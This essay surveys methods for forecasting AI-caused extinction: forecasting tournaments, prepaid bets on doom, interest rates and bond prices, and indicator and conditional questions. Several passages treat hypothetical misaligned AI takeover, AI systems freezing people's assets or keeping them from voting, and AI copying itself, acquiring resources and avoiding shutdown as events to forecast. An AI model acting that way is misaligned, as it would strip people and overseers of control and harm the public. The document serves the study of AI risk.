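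But this only shows which group had a better idea of how fast AI would improve. Someone can expect rapid progress and still think people will keep AI under control. The superforecasters did connect progress with danger, and their estimate of extinction through AI more than quadrupled when they assumed that somebody would build AGI by 2070. Four times 0.38% is about 1.5%, which is half of the experts' 3%. So even a superforecaster who became certain of AGI by 2070 would probably disagree with the experts about the danger.

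Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat the simple methods of predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute says this is because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians were perhaps slightly better than predicting no change, but not better than extending the trend.

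Always predicting no change would also produce an excellent record on extinction, because a forecast of 0% every year would never receive a bad score. The same rule failed on the Olympiad gold because it excludes anything new, and an AI takeover would be new.

### What the missing correlation means

The institute then checked whether participants who had been most accurate on the 38 questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations between short-run accuracy and views about various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

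Neither the people worried about AI nor the sceptics scored clearly worse on the checkable questions, so their scores are not a good basis for trusting one group over the other. This is evidence against the views that the worried group were simply bad forecasters and that the sceptics were simply complacent.

The result doesn't rule out a weak link between accuracy and risk estimates, though. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so a weaker one could easily go unnoticed. With only 38 questions, luck also affects each person's score, which hides real relationships. If luck accounted for three quarters of the differences in accuracy, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as only about 0.15. And if the participants were about equally skilled, as the small gaps between groups suggest, any link would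 be hard to find.

The 38 questions also covered several subjects, so a forecaster who was excellent on AI and poor on hydrogen could get an average overall score. A correlation based on the AI questions alone might look different, but it would rest on only four related benchmark results.

With a correlation near zero, short-run accuracy in this sample is little help in choosing between 3% and 0.38%. That doesn't mean the two estimates are equally good, or that the truth lies between them. Even a strong correlation would not resolve Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt about whether skill on ordinary questions carries over to AI takeover.

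Anyone who wants to defer to forecasters with strong records still has to decide which ones, because their estimates differ. Samotsvety, a forecasting group that had done very well in public competitions, put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe happened before sufficiently advanced AI arrived. Thirteen members took part. If Greenblatt is right that about a quarter of takeovers would lead to extinction, that implies about a 6% chance of extinction, some 16 times the superforecasters' median. However, the two groups answered different questions, and Samotsvety's members may have been more interested in AI to begin with.

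### Waiting for a longer record

Three months before the tournament, Tetlock and two colleagues warned that forecasting competitions are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

Testing long-range forecasting skill directly takes decades. *Long range subjective probability* uses predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for Tetlock's earlier research on political judgement, some of which could not be fully scored until 2022. It concentrates on national borders and on which countries have nuclear weapons to give the forecasters a fair chance, since these change slowly and rarely and their causes are fairly well known. Forecasters of AI takeover have no such history to go on.

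In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of 339 experts who forecast AI developments roughly every month. The panel should eventually give much more evidence about who predicts AI well than four benchmark results can, and its short-run results will start to arrive before the next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. The institute hopes to compare accuracy again in 2050. For now, superforecasters have a record of predicting only the next couple of years, while their 0.38% forecast covers the next eight decades.

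## Can bets and interest rates reveal how likely people think doom is?

Many people would rather see what a forecaster does with her money than wait decades for her track record. Someone who bet on doom in the ordinary way could never collect, so in a *prepaid bet* the person who expects humanity to survive pays first. The person who expects doom repays him with a premium if the world is still there on an agreed date. The bet is in effect a loan from the optimist to the pessimist, so its terms might show what each of them believes.

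### Three prepaid bets

In the 2017 bet, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if people are still around on 1 January 2030. If Caplan dies, his heirs can collect, and if Yudkowsky dies, his main heir has to pay as long as the inheritance is worth more than $200.

*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes a much larger bet. Vasco Grilo had lost faith in charities that work on existential risk and wanted more money for animal welfare, so he looked for somebody very worried about AI. Greg Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group Colbourn supports that campaigns to halt AI development. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive in January 2028, they owe Grilo, or a charity Grilo chooses, €20,000, adjusted for US inflation.

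Colbourn has since made a smaller bet with Caplan on the 2017 terms. As Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, he paid Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. None of the three bets had come due by October 2026.

### What the lender's terms show

Suppose a lender pays $1 now, and the borrower owes him k dollars after T years unless the world has ended. Let p be the chance that he never gets the money. If he had put the dollar into an investment with a yearly return of r after inflation, he would have (1 + r)^T dollars. The two choices are equally good when

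(1 − p) × k = (1 + r)^T,

so his break-even probability is

p* = 1 − (1 + r)^T / k.

Grilo set his terms by comparing the bet with investing in stocks. World stock markets returned about 5% a year after inflation from 1900 to 2022, so €10,000 would grow to about €12,000 in the 3.67 years of the bet. That is 60% of the €20,000 payout, so he could accept up to a 40% chance of getting nothing.

| Bet | Paid first | Owed later | Real interest per year | Break-even p* at r = 5% |
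|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 5.5% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 21% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | 19% or more | about 40% |

At r = 5.5%, the break-even for the 2017 bet drops to about zero, because $100 would double in 13 years anyway. This is why Caplan called it mainly a bet that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would stay below 5.5%.

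Even on a simple reading, these terms reveal very little about how likely a lender thinks extinction is. Grilo guesses the risk is about one in ten million per year, but someone who put the chance of extinction by 2028 at 30% could have accepted the same deal.

The formula also assumes that the investment is certain to pay out, but it wouldn't after extinction. Suppose a lender thinks there is a 90% chance that everyone will be dead by 2028. The bet gives him €20,000 and the stock market gives him €12,000, but he can spend the money only if he survives. The chance of extinction therefore reduces the value of both choices equally and doesn't affect which is better. He should prefer the bet, even though he expects to die before he collects, as long as there is less than a 40% chance that the borrower won't pay if he survives.

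The break-even does apply to doom if the lender would otherwise have spent the money straight away, because he gives up something he could have enjoyed whether or not doom came. But an outsider rarely knows what the lender would have done with the money.

### Why borrow from an optimist?

The borrower's side looks more promising as evidence, because she accepts a high interest rate thinking she may never have to pay. Grilo explained Colbourn's choice by calculating that someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of doom before 2028 would break even if she borrowed €10,000 and agreed to repay €20,000, since her expected repayment is half of that.

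Yudkowsky has since objected to bets of this kind, according to commenters on Grilo's post. If the borrower has to keep the repayment safe, she can't use that money before doom. Suppose she has €20,000 in savings and accepts Grilo's €10,000. The bet leaves her worse off whether or not the world ends. To be sure of repaying him, she has to invest about €16,700 at 5%, which leaves her €13,300 to spend before the end, compared with €20,000 without the bet. If the world survives, she will have nothing left after repaying him, whereas without the bet she could have spent the same €13,300 and had €8,000 in 2028.

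She could avoid this result by earning more than 21% a year on her investments, as Colbourn hoped to do through start-ups and cryptocurrency. But then she would be betting on her investments, which she could do however likely she thought doom was.

Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter, compared the bet with an ordinary loan. Colbourn could borrow €10,000, give it to PauseAI and pay back perhaps €15,000 in four years. A bank can't collect after extinction either, so the loan and the bet cost the same if the world ends, and the loan is cheaper if it doesn't. Anyone who can get such a loan should prefer it to the bet, whether they think the chance of doom is 1% or 99%.

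Colbourn replied that he couldn't get a bank loan because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise and he might lose the collateral. That is a good reason for him to take the bet, but it means the 21% partly reflects his limited access to credit, not only how likely he thinks doom is.

Colbourn also wanted to spend the money early on preventing doom, and thought that a euro given to PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than two euros in 2028. This answers the objection about locked-up savings only if he couldn't have given his own money instead. This reasoning works best for someone whose wealth is in a house, which they can live in until the debt comes due and then sell if the world survives. Colbourn owned a rental house, and said he would sell it if necessary to settle bets of up to $250,000.

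Colbourn's main motive, though, was to show publicly how serious he was, so he would have preferred an opponent who wanted AI to go faster. Grilo was broadly on his side. One commenter disliked this use of bets because other people can't tell how much of the price is for publicity. Several people offered to bet against Colbourn, some for six-figure sums, but hardly anybody offered to join him. With so many willing lenders he could probably have got better terms, which again suggests that the interest rate wasn't his main concern.

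Caplan says he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. How much sense such borrowing makes depends on how likely they think extinction is. Someone who shares Hubinger's view that there is a 10% chance of extinction within a decade has a 10% chance of never having to repay a loan due at the end of it. That justifies paying only about 1 percentage point more interest per year than she would otherwise accept, which would persuade hardly anyone to take out a huge loan. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance of extinction by 2030 should accept almost any rate on a loan due after that, provided she has something she wants to spend the money on.

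She might also manage her savings as if people will survive, even if she thinks that's unlikely, because her savings only matter in that case.

### Will the borrower pay?

A borrower who was spending everything she has would be giving her lender his best evidence that she believes in doom, but also his best evidence that she won't be able to repay him. One commenter said that for this reason nobody should accept such a bet with him.

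Grilo expected to receive about 90% of the benefits of his bet. He thought the world would look much the same at the end of 2027, so Colbourn wouldn't have become desperate enough to keep the money for his cause. Colbourn said he valued his reputation more than the sum at stake.

Strangers need better security than that. A borrower could leave the money with a trusted third party, but then she couldn't spend it. A smart contract could hold cryptocurrency as collateral, but prices swing so much that she would have to deposit far more than she owed. Colbourn also considered using his house as collateral, but someone who had consulted a lawyer told him a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. Another person suggested an ordinary loan secured by a mortgage, with one large payment after five years. That might work, but the contract wouldn't need to mention AI.

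bruce (2025), in *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers on AI doom*, shared a contract meant to make these deals easier to enforce. He gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, and Colbourn promised to pay $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation. Each payment depends on more than a billion biological humans being alive at the time. The interest works out at about 21% a year, as in Grilo's bet.

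Splitting the payment in two warns the lender early if the borrower can't or won't pay. The first payment came due in July 2026, when far more than a billion people were alive. The population threshold also covers some takeovers that leave survivors. If AI killed eight billion people and Colbourn survived, he would owe nothing under the deed but would still owe Grilo €20,000.

### Betting on laws that might prevent doom

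Under a proposal posted online in 2026, people worried about doom would bet on something whose winnings they could collect, such as whether the United States will pass a moratorium on new AI data centres before 2030. If the moratorium makes survival more likely, a worried person has more use for money if it passes than if it doesn't, so she should bet that it will.

Suppose she gives the moratorium a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and thinks she has a 90% chance of surviving if it passes and a 50% chance if it doesn't. A dollar that arrives after it passes is worth 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as much to her as a dollar that arrives after it fails, so she should bet as if the odds were 1 to 5. She can pay up to about 17 cents for a share that pays $1 if the moratorium passes. Someone who also gives it a 10% chance but doesn't fear AI should be happy to sell at 13 cents. Both expect to gain, and the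 seller doesn't need an opinion about doom.

The proposal gives her a sensible reason to bet, but her 17 cents doesn't show how likely she thinks doom is, because someone who gave the moratorium a 17% chance but didn't fear AI would pay the same. If many worried people bought shares, they would also push the price above the real chance of a moratorium, making the market less useful for forecasting the law.

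Readers of the proposal weren't sure that money would always be worth more after a good law. If an excellent law made AI safe, people who wanted to spend their winnings on safety would have little left to buy. If AI then made everyone rich, they wouldn't need the winnings for themselves either. Money for safety work might do the most good when a law has only just passed or failed, and it is hard to know in advance which side of that point a law is on.

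Another reader pointed out that a $100 bet on a moratorium also gives the other bettor a $100 incentive to stop it. And the worried person can't spend that $100 campaigning for the moratorium while it is tied up in the bet.

### Interest rates as a loan between everyone

Few people make prepaid bets, but millions save and borrow. In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates should therefore reveal whether investors expect AI to transform the world soon. They later developed the argument into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

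If people expected to die next year, they would have no reason to save. Borrowers would have to offer more interest to attract the few savers who remained. The same would happen if people expected to be fabulously rich next year, because they would rather spend now, while they are comparatively poor. Economists summarise this in an equation:

r = ρ + σg.

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth of the economy. The term ρ measures how much people discount the future, partly because they might not live to see it. The term σ measures how strongly they prefer to spread their spending evenly over time.

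Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. Growth of 2% then gives an interest rate of 3%, and the 30% growth that some people expect from advanced AI gives 31%. Extinction risk raises ρ, so a 2% risk each year adds about 2 percentage points to the rate.

Real rates were low. At the end of 2022 the real rate on 30-year US government debt was 1.6%. In autumn 2021 the UK had sold a 50-year bond with a real rate of −2.4%, so its buyers accepted a guaranteed loss of purchasing power. Chow and colleagues concluded that either markets weren't expecting doom or an AI boom within 30 to 50 years, or they were badly mistaken. They suggested that, if markets were mistaken, people who expected AI soon should borrow or bet that rates would rise. Paul Christiano had said publicly that he was making, or had made, such a bet against 30-year government bonds.

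As evidence for the equation, they compared real rates on inflation-linked bonds in four countries with later economic growth, and found that higher rates tended to come before faster growth. This is weak support because the data cover only a few decades and both series move slowly. A critic pointed out that rates and growth both fell over the period, so the many observations might reflect a single shared decline.

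Nobody has a historical record of extinction risk to compare with interest rates, so the evidence that one affects the other comes from studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies show that people save and invest less when they expect to die sooner, but not that they respond the same way to a forecast that AI will kill everybody.

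### Doom and boom give the same rate

Even if the equation is right, we can't tell from a high interest rate alone whether investors expect faster growth or a higher risk of extinction. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, a 5% rate could mean that they expect 4% growth and no risk of extinction, or 2% growth and a 2% chance of extinction every year, which comes to about 45% over thirty years.

Chow and colleagues' own model has the same problem. They used one researcher's forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, in which the yearly chance starts at 2% and rises to 4%, and assumed that the AI would bring either 30% growth or extinction. With a 15% chance of misalignment, the model predicted a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if nobody expected such AI. Raising the chance of misalignment from 0% to 100% moved the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, so investors certain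 that the AI would cause extinction would want almost the same rate as investors certain that it would bring 30% growth.

Share prices don't reliably show how likely investors think doom is. A high price for a chipmaker suggests that they expect AI to be profitable and to be alive to receive the profits. But a low price doesn't necessarily mean that they expect doom, because a boom could raise interest rates and make distant profits worth less today.

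Interest rates are also too noisy to show a moderate fear of extinction. If every saver saw a 10% chance of extinction in the next ten years and no chance after that, the 10-year rate would be about 1 percentage point higher under the equation, and the 30-year rate about a third of a point higher. In 2022 alone, the 30-year real rate in the US rose by 2 percentage points. Chow and colleagues thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more likely causes than AI.

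Fear of a takeover that left survivors might even push interest rates down. Chow and colleagues note that people are thought to save more when they fear a disaster that would make them poorer without killing them. If Greenblatt is right that three in four takeovers would leave survivors, some people who fear AI might save more while others save less. Those who save more would also have to believe that the AI would let them keep their money.

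### Would informed investors move the rate?

An investor who learns something important can usually profit by trading on it, and her trades move the price. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a reply to Chow and colleagues, argues that this doesn't work for doom. (The EMH, or efficient market hypothesis, holds that prices already reflect all public information.) In its example, a machine will pay its owner $100 on the day after transformative AI arrives. By then the owner will be either dead or so rich that $100 means nothing. Nobody should pay for the machine the day before, so nobody should buy it two days before to resell it, and so on back to the present. A bet on AI doom likewise ties up the bettor's money until it is useless.

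A well-informed investor who expects doom can spend more of her own money now, but even a billionaire can't spend enough to affect the world's supply of savings. For interest rates to rise, something like tens of millions of people would have to save less. The reply therefore compares interest rates to a poll of the upper middle class in the US and the EU.

Chow and colleagues had partly anticipated this. Someone who bets that rates will rise can win before AI arrives, as long as other people become worried early enough. They thought she would expect that to happen unless she believed the takeover would be very sudden. But she would then be betting on when other people get worried, not on whether AI will kill everyone. A reader of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* added that no financial firm will pay an analyst to find out whether the chance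 of doom is 1% or 10%, because clients can't earn anything from the answer.

A commenter on the reply disagreed that investors who expect AI soon have nothing to buy. He said many of them had done well from AI shares and also liked cheap 30-year mortgages, because they gave some weight to futures in which AI is powerful and people keep their property. He thought that most of the investors who set bond prices simply didn't expect AGI soon. That supports Chow and colleagues' conclusion about market beliefs, but he based it on conversations with investors rather than on interest rates.

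Strange Loop Canon, a newsletter, considered what else a worried investor might buy. Shares in Nvidia pay if AI becomes important, but they aren't a bet on AI being deadly. Options that pay after a market crash would work if people panicked before the end, and a bank might design an "AI collapse" note for a rich enough customer. The newsletter started from the view that worried people should be able to find a suitable trade, but ended up agreeing with them that none exists for someone who expects doom to come without warning.

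### What bonds did when new AI models came out

Interest rates depend on many things, so *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at how they changed around AI news. The July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. If the equation above fully explained interest rates, impressive new models should have raised long-term rates, whether investors expected an economic boom or doom.

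Instead, the yield on some US government bonds (the yearly return that a buyer locks in) fell by more than 0.1 percentage points around an average release and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with thousands of sets of random dates. After correcting for having tested many bonds, they found changes this large about 4% of the time when they looked at three weeks on either side of each date, and 13% when they looked at six.

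They then divided the releases according to whether Metaculus forecasters had moved their predicted date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell mainly in the 17 cases where forecasters had moved it earlier. In the other 13, the change in yields wasn't statistically significant. So investors probably did react to AI progress, but in the opposite direction from the equation's prediction.

*Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), the paper's first version, concluded that the releases had made investors expect less growth, less existential risk or both. In the revision's simple model, each release lowered either expected yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. An extreme outcome means either extinction or such abundance that nobody needs money.

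Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that these effects may seem surprisingly large. The second effect totals 2.9 percentage points over 30 releases. If a fall in the perceived chance of an extreme outcome were the whole explanation, investors must have put that chance at about 3% a year before ChatGPT appeared, because a probability can't fall below zero. Over thirty years, that would be a 60% chance of extinction or the end of scarcity, and it is hard to believe that bond traders thought this in 2022.

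Economists have therefore looked for reasons why good news about AI might lower rates. One possibility is that AI makes the owners of companies richer while other people expect to lose their wages. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% but the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. Maresca's earlier model (2025), which is also reasonable, found that rates could instead rise as households race to build up wealth before AI arrives.

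The kind of growth may also matter. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected to Chow and colleagues' argument that economic growth "is not really one thing". People have less reason to save if growth means more of what they already buy, but they may want to save more if it means new products to pay for, such as a drug that adds twenty healthy years.

Another, more mundane explanation is that investors would accept a lower yield if faster growth made US government debt look safer. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig point out that faster growth brings the government much more tax revenue but raises its spending only a little. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth per year would raise the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion. Andrews and Farboodi checked the price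 of insurance against a US government default, which should have fallen if this explanation were right. It mostly didn't move, though they don't consider that decisive.

Yields also seem to depend on the type of model released. Daniel Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download. This might be because the two kinds of model make different people rich. If so, yields may reflect beliefs about who will profit from AI more than beliefs about whether it will kill anyone.

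Bond prices allow one direct test of beliefs about doom. After extinction, a dollar is worthless whether it comes from an ordinary bond or an inflation-linked one. If investors come to think there is a 10% chance of extinction by 2045, both kinds of bond due that year should lose 10% of their price, and the ratio between the two prices should stay the same. Andrews and Farboodi found that the ratio did change around AI releases for bonds with about nine years or more to run, so a change in the perceived chance of extinction can't be the only reason yields fell. Dollars would be just as worthless in a world of unlimited abundance, so the same test applies to hopes of abundance and can't distinguish them from fears of extinction.

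By early 2026, interest rates still did not reflect the boom that many people in the AI industry were predicting. Halperin discussed why in an interview recorded that March, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

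## Can questions that resolve earlier stand in for the final one?

Neither bets nor bond prices show clearly how likely people think doom is, so some researchers ask forecasters about events that might come before it. The *ultimate question* is the distant one that people want answered, such as whether AI causes human extinction by 2100. An *indicator question* resolves earlier, while people are still around to resolve it, and its answer should change one's forecast on the ultimate question. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that people can observe smaller losses of money or life, and might well learn something about larger risks from them.

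### Today's forecast is an average of tomorrow's

Suppose a forecaster puts doom at 20%. She gives a 10% chance to some warning event, such as an AI system killing a thousand people by 2030, and expects to raise her forecast to 50% if it happens. She isn't then free to choose what she will think if it doesn't happen, because of the law of total probability:

P(doom) = P(indicator) × P(doom given indicator) + P(no indicator) × P(doom given no indicator).

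With her numbers, 0.20 = 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × x, where x is what her forecast should be if the deadline passes without the event. Solving for x gives about 16.7%, down from 20%.

Suppose the warning event happens in 100 of 1,000 possible histories, and 50 of those 100 end in doom. Of the other 900, 150 end in doom.

Her forecast today must therefore equal the average forecast she expects to hold later. If she thinks the next few years will probably make her more worried on balance, she should be more worried already. The law also limits how often she can expect a large change of mind. McCaslin and colleagues describe a man who puts extinction at one in a million. He can give himself at most a one in a thousand chance of ever learning something that raises his estimate to 0.1%. By the same reasoning, a sceptic at 0.12% can give himself at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 12%. If he thinks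 a decade bad enough to take him there is more likely than that, 0.12% is too low.

Forecasters find it difficult to give consistent conditional probabilities. Many who worked with McCaslin and colleagues began with numbers that couldn't all be true, such as a 20% chance of doom, a 30% chance of the indicator and a 90% chance of doom given the indicator. The last two imply at least a 27% chance of doom. The survey software checked for this mistake and asked people to revise their answers.

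### Measuring what an answer would teach

The *value of information* of an indicator is how much a forecaster expects its answer to change her forecast on the ultimate question. It depends on how far each answer would move her and how likely she thinks that answer is. McCaslin and colleagues measure the size of a move from an old forecast b to a new forecast a with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

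D(a, b) = a × ln(a/b) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The value of information is the average size of the move over the two possible answers. Writing U for the ultimate question and C for the indicator,

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U)).

For the forecaster above, this is 0.10 × 0.223 + 0.90 × 0.0036, or about 0.026. It is also the improvement she expects in her logarithmic score on the ultimate question from learning the answer. (The score is only a unit of measurement here, as nobody could give it to her after extinction.)

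On its own, 0.026 is hard to interpret, so McCaslin and colleagues divide it by the most she could possibly learn, which is what she would gain if an oracle told her whether doom was coming. That maximum is the *entropy* of her forecast,

H = −P(U) × ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × ln(1 − P(U)),

and it comes to 0.50 for a forecast of 20%. Her indicator therefore has a *percentage of maximum* of 0.026/0.50, or about 5%. The table compares it with three other indicators for the same forecaster.

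| Chance of YES | Forecast after YES | Forecast after NO | Percentage of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 19.3% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 50% | 16.7% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 30% | 10% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 0% |

A question about an event that would nearly convince a forecaster of doom has a low value if she thinks the event is very unlikely. The most valuable of the four questions is one she gives a 50% chance of resolving yes, though either answer would move her probability of doom by only 10 percentage points.

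### Looking for good indicators

McCaslin and colleagues tested whether asking experts for indicators would produce better ones. Their study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and included 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. In an interview of about an hour, each person named events that were at least 10% likely and would make them much more worried. The researchers promised $1,000 to anyone whose idea became one of the most valuable questions, and turned the answers into 75 questions with written criteria.

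Eight superforecasters, all sceptical about extinction by AI, spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. The researchers used these quick forecasts to help choose a shorter list, and the superforecasters then spent roughly 20 minutes on each question on that list. For comparison, they also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold.

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference (p = .025). Among questions resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The highest score, 6.34% of the maximum, went to a question for 2050 about whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people and a panel of experts would consider the global response ineffective. A question about administrative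 disempowerment, in which AI systems freeze people's assets or keep them from voting, came second with 3.55%. The best popular question, on whether researchers would solve the alignment of superintelligence, scored 0.28%.

These results need some caution. The researchers chose most of their shortlist for its informativeness, but they chose the popular questions for the number of people using them. Questions become popular for reasons other than what they tell people about extinction, and a market on AI chess may be worth having for its own sake. The ninefold difference is also between small values, as the interview questions for 2030 averaged about 1.2% of the maximum.

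With only eight forecasters, one person can also determine the ranking. The 3.55% came mainly from a forecaster who gave administrative disempowerment a 0.5% chance but would have raised his forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. His score for the question was 25% of the maximum, so the other seven must have averaged about 0.5%. The 6.34% also came mainly from one person's strong opinion. McCaslin and colleagues kept such answers because an outlier among eight people might represent a real faction in a larger group.

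A separate group of 11 experts worried about AI rated some of the same questions, with four to six people rating each. They expected to learn far more from the distant questions (an average of 5.9% of the maximum) than from those resolving by 2030 (0.63%), so the questions that resolve first may do little to settle the argument.

The same answer can also move two groups' forecasts in opposite directions. One question resolves YES if nobody has built an aligned AGI by 2070. If it resolved YES, the experts would have raised their forecasts by half on average. The superforecasters would have lowered theirs by a fifth, perhaps because they thought the lack of an aligned AGI would probably mean that nobody had built AGI at all.

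More recent forecasts suggest that a broader question might do as well as the winners. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked a panel of experts about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median forecast for such a catastrophe by 2050 was 2% overall, 1% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 5% if it is rapid, meaning that AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Someone who held all three views and ignored anything between slow and rapid progress would have to give rapid progress a 25% chance. For that person, finding out in 2030 which had happened would be worth about 6.5% of the maximum. But medians from a panel need not fit together as one person's forecasts would, and this catastrophe is smaller than extinction.

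### Can an indicator bring two camps together?

An indicator can be useful to one person but do little to settle a disagreement between two people. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions that would do both. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

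By the end, the sceptics' median forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants had lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

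One of the best questions for 2030 was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments but would take such a demonstration seriously. The worried group would be somewhat reassured if years of progress passed without one. But for a typical pair of opponents, the answer was expected to narrow the gap between their forecasts only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

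The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the project, doubts that any single question could do much better when people disagree this strongly, because "if such a question existed, they would already disagree less." The law of total probability partly supports this. Suppose a worried forecaster at 20% and a sceptic at 0.1% both give an indicator a 30% chance. A YES would move them to 30% and 0.3%, and a NO would move them to 15.7% and almost zero. The gap between them would be 29.7 points after a YES and 15.7 after a NO. Weighted by the chance of each answer, the average gap is 19.9 points, the same as now. The average gap stays the same for any indicator that both sides consider equally likely, unless an answer would make the sceptic the more worried of the two, in which case it grows.

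So they have to disagree about the indicator itself. Suppose she gives it an 80% chance of resolving YES and he gives it 10%. A NO would lower her forecast to 4% and his to about 0.01%, shrinking the gap to 4 points. A YES would raise hers to 24% and his to 0.9%, nine times what it was, but leave them 23 points apart, further than when they started. Because he starts at 0.1%, his forecast can multiply many times and still be far below hers.

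The two camps often expect the same things. In the 2023 project, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people mentally in over 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Such an event would do little to show which group's forecasts were better.

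Part of the disagreement in 2023 was also about timing. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing, the sceptics' median forecast was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. A question that resolves in 2030 can do little to settle a disagreement about which century these outcomes would happen in.

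Both groups found it highly informative to ask whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. That may be sensible, since trusted colleagues probably change their minds for a reason, but the question doesn't specify what that reason would be.

### Chains and pairs

Forecasters can also break the ultimate question into steps. The first question in Metaculus's Ragnarök series is whether a catastrophe will kill at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Later questions cover whether AI or something else caused it and whether a catastrophe with that cause would kill at least 95% of people. Each step assumes the one before it, so multiplying their probabilities gives a forecast for the whole chain. Forecasts of 10% for the catastrophe, 30% for AI as its cause and 40% for near-extinction after that imply a 1.2% chance of near-extinction through AI.

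A chain of questions has an advantage over one big question, because 90% of humanity could survive a catastrophe that just met the first threshold and could resolve that question. But further along the chain, forecasters are again unlikely to survive to be scored on some outcomes. Suppose a forecaster expects a 5% chance of being alive after a near-extinction and an 80% chance after a smaller AI catastrophe, and would value points equally in both cases. Her scoring weight for the last step is 0.05/0.80, or about 0.06, so if she believes the probability is 40%, the formula for her best report gives 4%. A near-extinction would leave about 400 million people, and if they then died out, nobody could resolve the Metaculus question about their extinction as YES.

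The chain also works only if the catastrophe unfolds in stages or stops partway. If an AI killed everyone in an afternoon, every step would have happened, but nobody would be left to resolve the questions.

A *conditional pair* consists of two forecasts of the same event, one assuming that the indicator happens and one assuming that it doesn't. When the indicator resolves, Metaculus annuls the forecast whose condition failed and keeps the other open. Metaculus hosts four such pairs about AI reducing the human population below 5,000, to accompany the study by McCaslin and colleagues.

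Manifold has the same pairs in *Conditional on the following events*. In May 2026 it showed a 45% chance if developers had shut down an AI by 2050 because it was seeking power, and 13% if they hadn't. It showed 34% if administrative disempowerment had happened by 2030, and 8% if it hadn't.

The law of total probability gives a quick check on these numbers. A separate Manifold market had put the power-seeking shutdown at 66%, which implies an overall risk of 0.66 × 45% + 0.34 × 13%, or about 34%. Manifold's market on administrative disempowerment had stood at 34%, which implies about 17%. These are forecasts of the same event, so they can't both be right. Metaculus's forecast for it was 2%. The prices date from different months, and only two people had traded on the pairs, so the mismatch is no evidence about AI, but it does show that pairs can expose an inconsistency decades before 2100.

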